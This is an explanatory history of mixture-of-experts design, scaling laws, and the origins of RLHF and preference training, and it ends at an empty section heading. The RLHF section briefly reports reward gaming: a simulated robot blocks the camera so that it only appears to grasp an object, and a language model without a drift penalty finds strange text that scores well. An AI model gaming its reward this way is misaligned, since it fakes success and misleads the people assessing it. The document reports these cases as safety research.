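DeepSeek redesigned the experts within months of its founding in 2023. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) identified two problems with using only 8 or 16 large experts. Each expert must handle many unrelated kinds of knowledge, and several experts learn the same common material.

To address the first problem, they split each expert into smaller ones and used proportionally more of them, without changing the amount of calculation. Choosing two experts from 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing eight from 64 allows about 4.4 billion. To address the second, they set aside shared experts that process every token, so the others don't all have to learn the basics. They credit an early form of shared experts to Samyam Rajbhandari and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022 for engineering reasons.

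Dai and colleagues tested the design by training several models on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives their loss on the Pile, a large collection of English text. The first four models are the main comparison, and the last two are larger models that show how much computation the older designs would need to match the new one.

| Model | Calculation per 2,000 tokens (trillion FLOP) | Loss (lower is better) |
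|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.9 | 2.060 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.9 | 1.881 |
| GShard | 4.3 | 1.867 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 4.3 | 1.808 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 5.8 | 1.808 |
| Dense with 16 times the feed-forward parameters | 24.6 | 1.806 |

GShard and DeepSeekMoE had the same number of parameters, about 2 billion in total, and used the same number per token, so the improvement from 1.867 to 1.808 comes from the arrangement of the experts. Dai and colleagues also compared a larger, 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE with the company's dense 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeekMoE performed about as well overall with 40% of the computation. It was better at recalling facts (64.8% against 59.7% on a trivia test) but worse on MMLU (45.0% against 48.2%).

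DeepSeek also changed how load is balanced among experts. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), it proposed giving each expert a bias, a number added to its score when the router picks the top few. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones, by 0.001 in DeepSeek-V3. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, and the weights on their outputs still come from the original scores. The load-balancing penalty was still a standard remedy in October 2026, when *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) noted that it can harm the main task by working against specialization.

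DeepSeek tested the method on a model with 229 billion parameters. The model scored higher with it than with the penalty on a set of school mathematics problems (74.5 against 70.7) and a programming test (46.3 against 40.2), but lower on MMLU (67.2 against 68.3). The older penalty balanced the load within each sequence of text, whereas the bias balances it over a whole batch, so a sequence of pure code can rely on a few experts. An experiment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* suggests that this difference, rather than the removal of the penalty, produced the gains. When DeepSeek applied a penalty to the whole batch, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.253, the same as with the bias, compared with 2.258 for the sequence-level penalty. DeepSeek-V3 keeps a very weak sequence-level penalty to prevent extreme cases.

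### Who uses experts in 2026

Several developers of large open-weight models publish figures showing that only some of a model's parameters are active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion total parameters, with 42 billion active. The K2 Team also gives both figures for its largest model.

Two other models very probably use a mixture-of-experts design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion. Size alone is not proof, but a dense model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 75 times as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3. Both companies also used mixture-of-experts designs in earlier flagship models, Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3.

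Less is known about the strongest models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the top four models on one widely used index in September 2026 were all closed. Google has said that Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 are mixture-of-experts models, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are too. But outsiders cannot confirm how many experts the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, or in some cases whether they have any.

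### Who gets the credit

Researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto came up with the idea of dividing work among experts under a gating network, and published it in 1991. In 2017, researchers at Google Brain and Jagiellonian University gave the first convincing demonstration in large language models, and Google then scaled the method up in transformers. Mixtral is the earliest well-documented example of a widely used chat model with experts, though a closed model may have used them earlier without its maker disclosing it.

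Mixture-of-experts models took decades to catch on, and their purpose changed in that time. In 1991 the aim was to stop subtasks from interfering with one another. Using experts to add parameters with little extra computation became practical only with large text collections and clusters of fast chips.

DeepSeek was a newcomer whose design beat Google's at equal compute. But it started from architectures that Google had published, and researchers from Peking, Tsinghua and Nanjing universities co-wrote the paper. DeepSeek then used its new design in DeepSeek-V3, the base for its reasoning model R1. Others, including the K2 Team, have since adopted the design.

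## Who showed that larger models trained on more text improve predictably?

Mixture-of-experts layers let developers enlarge a model with less additional compute, but developers still have to decide how large to make the model and how much text to train it on. Two lines of research inform that decision. Work on generative pretraining showed that a model trained only to predict text learns abilities that carry over to other tasks, and that larger models learn more of them. Work on scaling laws measured how fast the loss falls as model size, training text and compute increase. OpenAI became central to both lines of research after others had started them.

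### Pretraining before GPT

Until about 2018, most language systems learned each task from examples that people had labeled by hand, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Labels are expensive, while raw text is nearly free. Researchers partly solved this problem by learning a vector for each word from raw text and giving the system these vectors as extra input. Gundersen cites work from 2010 in which this improved the best systems of the time. But each word had the same vector in every sentence, so the vector for "bank" didn't distinguish a river bank from a savings bank.

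In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le of Google reused a whole network instead. They trained an LSTM on raw text, then used its parameters as the starting point for training on labeled examples. On the raw text, the network learned either to predict the next word or to compress a passage into a vector and reproduce the passage from it. Both versions made the later training more stable and improved the results. According to Gundersen, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston had already applied a neural language model to several tasks in 2008.

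Two groups took this further in early 2018. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) introduced ULMFiT. Jeremy Howard was at fast.ai, a small research and teaching group, and the University of San Francisco. Sebastian Ruder was at the National University of Ireland, Galway, and Aylien, a Dublin company. In ULMFiT, a three-layer LSTM learns to predict Wikipedia text, then text from the target task, and only then learns to classify (*Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation*, 2019). The same network beat specially engineered systems on six classification tasks. A pair of these models, one reading forwards and one backwards, misclassified 4.6% of the film reviews in the test set.

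The other group, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, kept a separate system for each task but gave it better word vectors. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) describes the method, ELMo, in which a language model processes the sentence in both directions. Each word's vector combines all the model's internal layers and so depends on the surrounding words. Adding ELMo to existing systems improved results on every task the team tried and cut errors by up to 20%.

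### From GPT to GPT-3

OpenAI used the transformer for pre-training later in 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues named the work of Dai and Le and of Howard and Ruder as the closest to their own. They objected that the LSTMs in that work could use only nearby words. Their model, GPT, had 12 layers and used only the decoder side of the transformer, which generates text from left to right. They trained it for 100 passes over about 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books for their long stretches of continuous text, whereas the sentences in a similarly sized dataset used for ELMo were shuffled.

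After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model by training it further on labeled examples of each task. They rewrote each task as a string of tokens instead of building a new network for it. For a multiple-choice question, the model read the passage and question with each possible answer in turn, and a small added layer scored each combination. GPT set records on nine of 12 tasks. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier system. On one small dataset of 2,490 examples, it scored 56.0%, below an earlier system's 61.7%.

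Google responded within months with *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which let every token draw on the words to both its left and its right. Predicting the next word would be trivial in such a network, because that word is already in the input, so BERT learned by filling in words hidden during training. This suited tasks that require understanding a given text. BERT was the better model by the measures of 2018, setting records on eleven tasks and scoring 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests on which GPT had scored 72.8. But it still needed fine-tuning for every task, and a network that relies on the words on both sides is poorly suited to writing.

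OpenAI kept the left-to-right design and tried to do without fine-tuning. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), which introduced GPT-2, gives a practical reason: systems needed hundreds to thousands of examples to learn a task well, and people could not keep creating datasets at the necessary rate. OpenAI tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", giving it tasks with no labeled examples, and plotted the results against model size.

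GPT-3 followed in 2020. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes it as functionally similar to GPT-2. The difference was scale, with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion and 570 gigabytes of text instead of 40. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports on eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that their average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with size, and rose faster when the prompt included examples. The largest version beat systems built for specific tasks on only some of those tasks.

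All eight versions trained on 300 billion tokens, so comparing them isolates the effect of size but doesn't show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done as well.

### Learning curves at Baidu and MIT

Researchers had been studying the effect of more data for decades. In the early 1990s Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to show that a system's error should follow a power law:

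error ∝ m^(−b)

Here m is the number of training examples. Under a power law, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage, and a larger b means a bigger cut. The theory gave values of 0.5, 1 or 2 for b. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs on up to a billion words of text to choose between easily confused words, and their results also seem to follow a power law.

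Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, carried out the first broad test on modern neural networks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They studied translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained models on subsets of each dataset, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model size for each subset. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

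Power laws appeared in all four areas, but with much smaller exponents than the theory gave. For models that predict words, the exponent b was about 0.066, so doubling the text lowers the loss by only 4.4%, and halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. Different recurrent designs had almost the same exponent. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, which suggested that better design alone could not remove the need for more data. The best model size also grew predictably, roughly as the amount of text to the power 0.7.

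Baidu's curves tracked error against data, with a separate curve for model size. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put both into one formula. Leaving aside a correction for models so small that they merely guess, it is:

error ≈ a n^(−α) + b m^(−β) + c

In this version, n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that remains however large both become. Researchers at MIT led the team, which included members at York University, Harvard, Tel Aviv University and the company Neural Magic. They fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the error of larger runs. The predictions were off by less than 5% on average for both images and Wikipedia text. However, their largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

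### OpenAI's scaling laws

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which extended this work to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They described Baidu's research as perhaps the closest to theirs and noted that the MIT team had fitted a similar formula. Nine of the ten authors listed only OpenAI as their affiliation. Jared Kaplan also listed Johns Hopkins University, so that university shares the credit.

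They found that the loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076 when text is plentiful, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. When the model is large enough, the loss is proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.095. The shape of the network mattered far less: a wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

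They also tied both quantities to compute. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 N D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens. For GPT-3, C is about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

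With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C to the power 0.73, where C is the computation used for training, while the amount of text grows only as C to the power 0.27. They wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data" and recommended training very large models and ending the training well before the models stopped improving.

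"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that its own equations would eventually contradict each other, because the recommended amount of text grew so slowly that the predicted loss would fall below what that much text could support. The paper estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and concluded that the laws must fail at or before that point.

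Developers followed the advice anyway. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that it influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

### DeepMind's correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind re-examined which model size is best for a given compute budget. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best size in three ways. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each, using less text for the larger models. The best size for each budget was the one with the lowest final loss, and they estimated that it grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46.

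OpenAI's and DeepMind's exponents imply quite different plans for a laboratory that gets ten times as much compute:

OpenAI: 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times the parameters, 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times the text

DeepMind: 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times the parameters, 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times the text

The difference between the two recommended model sizes grows with compute. Given a thousand times the compute, the model should be about 155 times as large under OpenAI's rule and about 32 times as large under DeepMind's.

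DeepMind's third method fits a formula of the same shape as the core of the MIT one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives penalties of about 0.05 for size and 0.25 for text. Most of its avoidable loss therefore came from too little training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94.

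DeepMind built that second model, Chinchilla. The table compares it with other large models of the period, with compute calculated using the 6ND rule.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
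| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

On the MMLU exam Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and did worse on four. It also took about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher.

The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla used a newer version of the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that this change helps by itself. They had also run only two models at that scale. But in a smaller experiment at 10²¹ FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model chosen using their rule also beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model chosen using OpenAI's.

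### Why OpenAI's estimate was off

DeepMind attributed the gap to OpenAI's learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, but OpenAI had used the same long schedule for every model, regardless of how much text it was trained on. Two later studies tested this explanation and found it accounted for little of the gap.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce of Microsoft Research and Song of MIT pointed to the way OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out the tables that turn tokens into vectors, because its curves looked cleaner without them. These tables are a tiny part of a large model but most of a very small one. Pearce and Song fitted a formula to DeepMind's model designs. By that formula, a model with 1 million parameters outside the tables has about 5.7 million in total, while one with 1 billion has 1.05 billion.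 OpenAI's count grows 1,000-fold between these two models, but the full count grows only about 180-fold. Leaving out the tables therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and analyzed the runs both ways, they got an exponent of 0.49 with the tables and 0.74 without.

Porian and colleagues, mainly at Tel Aviv University and the University of Washington, reproduced OpenAI's approach and then fixed one problem at a time, using over 900 training runs. The exponents below are from their main dataset.

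| Change | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Count the computation in the final layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.497 |

During warm-up, the learning rate rises from zero at the start of training. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models needed extra text to get through it, so the amount of text required appeared high at small compute budgets and appeared to grow slowly as budgets increased. OpenAI also processed about half a million tokens per update at every model size, so the small models got only a few hundred updates.

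Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, while Porian and colleagues attribute well under half of it to counting. One likely reason is that Porian and colleagues had a larger gap to explain. They began near OpenAI's raw exponent of 0.88, which OpenAI had adjusted to 0.73 to account for batch size. Both studies end up very close to DeepMind's 0.5.

DeepMind's paper also needed a correction. Its formula implies an exponent of 0.46, slightly below the paper's other two estimates. Pearce and Song report that the research group Epoch AI found small errors in the fitting, and that the corrected formula gives 0.51.

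### How developers use scaling laws now

DeepMind's result survives as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, though *EfficientLLM* (2025) cautions that the exact ratio may vary. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so a model that handles T tokens over its lifetime needs roughly:

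total compute ≈ 6 N D + 2 N T

Once T exceeds three times D, running the model takes more compute than training it did. A developer who expects heavy use does better with a smaller model trained on far more text than the rule implies. The K2 Team, for example, pretrained its largest model on about 660 tokens per active parameter, or 40 counting all parameters. Neither number is strictly comparable with 20, because DeepMind fitted its formula to dense models.

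Developers also use scaling laws to choose training settings, as the K2 Team did with its learning rate. Porian and colleagues followed DeepSeek in fitting similar laws for the learning rate and batch size, and their results roughly agree with DeepSeek's.

The formulas are still changing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the OpenAI and DeepMind formulas. On one set of training runs, its error when extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the DeepMind formula's (0.47 against 1.48). Far outside the fitted range, where a laboratory planning its largest model most needs a forecast, their errors were nearly equal (2.32 against 2.46).

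Even an accurate forecast predicts only a model's loss, and Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth decline in loss could hide sudden changes in what the model can do.

### Who did what

Google has the best claim to the idea of generative pretraining, through Dai and Le's work in 2015. The first convincing demonstrations came from fast.ai, the Allen Institute and their university and company partners, who all used LSTMs. OpenAI gave the first convincing demonstration with a transformer, then scaled the method up from GPT to GPT-3 in two years and brought it to a wide public with ChatGPT.

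The idea behind scaling laws goes back to theorists in the early 1990s. Baidu demonstrated the laws for modern neural networks, and the MIT-led team showed that one formula could cover both model size and data. OpenAI extended the work to larger scales and added compute as a factor. It was also the first to rely on the result to build a very large model, which counts as deployment for a planning method. OpenAI's reputation for discovering scaling laws is therefore only partly deserved, and DeepMind worked out the balance between model size and text that later developers took as their starting point.

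## Where did learning from human feedback come from?

Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, but a model that predicts text well may still not do what a user asks. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request like text on a random web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's judgments, gave a simple answer about people who went to the Moon and took pictures.

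InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a model makes far more attempts than people could score. RLHF therefore trains a second model to predict people's judgments and uses its predictions as the reward.

### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

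For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the reward, instead of a probability for each token.

The link between rewards and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

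P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for answers A and B. If they are 3 and 2, the difference is 1 and A has a 73% chance of being preferred. With equal rewards the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 2 it is 88%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

The training loss has the same form as in pretraining, but uses the probability the formula gives to the contractor's actual choice. If the reward model gives A a 73% chance of being picked and the contractor picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the contractor picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger change to the two rewards, in B's favor.

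In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model scores the answers without any human help. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI published in 2017, adjusts the language model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score includes a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

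π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y for prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer has a reward of 2, β is 0.1, and training has made the answer 100 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the penalty is 0.46 and the model gets 1.54. The penalty matters because the reward model has learned only from answers like those the starting model writes. Far from these its scores mean little, and a language model under no restraint will find strange text that happens to score well.

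### University research on human judgments

Researchers trained software on human feedback long before language models could hold a conversation. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Charles Isbell and colleagues with the first software agent to learn from human reward and punishment. Their agent, Cobot, operated in a text-based online world and learned from people's feedback in addition to a reward from the environment.

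*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), from the University of Texas at Austin, proposed training an agent from human feedback alone. A person watches the agent and gives positive or negative feedback. The agent learns a model that predicts this feedback, then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. This was an early reward model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists TAMER among the first work to resemble modern RLHF. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) showed that people with no technical training could teach such agents. In one experiment, volunteers trained a Tetris player in about 15 minutes, after ten minutes of practice.

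TAMER learned from people's scores, whereas RLHF mostly learns from their comparisons. Comparisons came from a line of research in Europe. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described a loop in which a robot demonstrates a behavior, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, a program estimates from the rankings how good any behavior is, and the robot uses the estimate to construct new candidates. The team worked at the French research institutes INRIA and CNRS and at Université Paris-Sud. In *APRIL* (2012), they used robot swarms to explain why rankings help. An expert can hardly write down a reward for a swarm or demonstrate what each robot should do, but can often tell which of two attempts is better.

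Fürnkranz, Park and colleagues, some of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, developed a related framework in 2012. They tested it with preferences calculated from simulated outcomes rather than collected from people. By December 2016, the field had enough research for Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) to submit a 46-page review, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

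### A joint paper by two rivals

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this research to deep neural networks. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. One network learned a reward from these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, while another learned to act in ways that increased that reward.

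Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the Paris group's basic approach. But the Paris experiments had involved robots with four degrees of freedom and rewards built from hand-chosen features. The new experiments involved dozens of degrees of freedom or raw video-game images, and the networks had to learn which features mattered. Comparing clips instead of whole performances also made better use of people's time. Christiano's team gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as the Paris group with less than ten times the human effort.

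On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. Human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning on Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car. On Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level. The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a goal with no existing score, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

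The method was also cheap. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, about 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing would cost $25. This was probably the paper's most important result, since the usual objection to training on human judgment was that it would require too many judgments.

OpenAI and DeepMind were competitors, but each had three authors on the paper by Christiano and colleagues, according to *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017). Tom Brown's affiliation differs between sources. One version of the paper gives only a personal e-mail address for Brown, and the conference version gives Google Brain. Leike and colleagues place Brown at OpenAI for this work, so the credit belongs to OpenAI and DeepMind, not Google Brain.

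Both laboratories presented the work as safety research. They argued that a goal written by hand is easy to get slightly wrong, and that a capable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous. They also published failures of their method. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, a system playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win.

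### From robots to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, all at OpenAI, applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They took the drift penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had earlier trained networks with rewards based on music theory.

The easier task was to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labelers picked the best of four continuations 5,000 times, and people then preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. On the harder task, summarizing, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source after 60,000 choices. Labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people, but not to ones made by copying the first three sentences of an article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers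 were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, which would have taught the model to copy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the labelers picked the same option as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Researchers outside OpenAI were also working on learning from human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues mention concurrent work by Florian Böhm and colleagues, including researchers at Darmstadt, that used 2,500 human ratings to train a reward function for summaries.

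In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed much of the labeling problem. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. The labelers ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The team also used larger models in the style of GPT-3 and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

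People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models' longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. That version was trained only on Reddit posts, but its summaries of news articles were nearly as good as the human-written ones.

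### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended the method from summaries to whatever its customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Across model sizes, InstructGPT also added made-up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a given text (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but did no better on tests of social bias.

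OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, so the small model's win doesn't show that it had more knowledge. It also reports that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning.

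The contractors who judged InstructGPT's outputs had also supplied its training data, which could have biased the results in its favor. To check, the team hired other contractors who had produced none of the data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Even so, the training reflects the preferences of a small group of people. Two contractors agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time, which limits how well any reward model can predict a contractor's choice.

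In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its service for developers. It described this as the first use in a product of its alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. But OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to the announcement that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" training method. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that people had rated highly, and used a reward model and PPO only for its successor, text-davinci-003. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the same distinction from OpenAI's list of its models. Human feedback therefore shaped commercial models before full RLHF did.

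OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with the same methods as InstructGPT, but added conversations in which trainers wrote both sides (OpenAI, 2022). The trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI repeated the reward-model and PPO steps several times. The company admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

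### Instruction tuning

Another way to make a model follow instructions is to train it on many instructions paired with correct responses, which researchers call instruction tuning. Google's FLAN, published in September 2021, took existing datasets for tasks such as translation and question answering, rewrote the examples as instructions, and fine-tuned a model on all of them together. T0, from a large collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, did much the same a month later. Models trained this way get better at kinds of tasks they weren't trained on. The first step of InstructGPT is also a form of instruction tuning, using answers that people wrote for the purpose.

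Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data and compared the resulting models with InstructGPT. Every model in the table has 175 billion parameters.

| Alternative | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 data | 79% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN data | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' demonstrations | 73% |

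The comparison with demonstrations is the best evidence that the reward model and reinforcement learning added something beyond good examples. The comparisons with FLAN and T0 are less fair, since the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Only about 18% of their requests were for classification or question answering, which are common in academic datasets. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which has no single right answer.

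### Replacing the people and the reward model

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and Anthropic replaced many of them with a model's judgments. In constitutional AI, which it published in December 2022, developers write a list of principles. The model criticizes its own draft answers using a principle and rewrites them, and the developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then picks which of two answers fits the principles better, and the developers train the reward model on these choices. In the original work, the model judged harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who worked on the 2017 paper at OpenAI, had co-founded Anthropic by then.

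Stanford researchers removed a different part of the procedure in 2023. Their direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It relies on a mathematical fact about the penalized reward R above. For the model that maximizes R on average, the reward of any answer must satisfy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

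When this goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, the constant cancels, because both answers respond to the same prompt. What remains is a formula for people's choices that contains only the two language models:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

d = β [log(π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)) − log(π(B|x) / ρ(B|x))]

Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones. With β at 0.1, suppose training has made A 150 times more likely than at the start and B 150 times less likely. Then d is about 1, and the formula again gives A a 73% chance. DPO's simplicity made preference training much easier for small groups, but large companies used it too, including Meta for Llama 3 in 2024.

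### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

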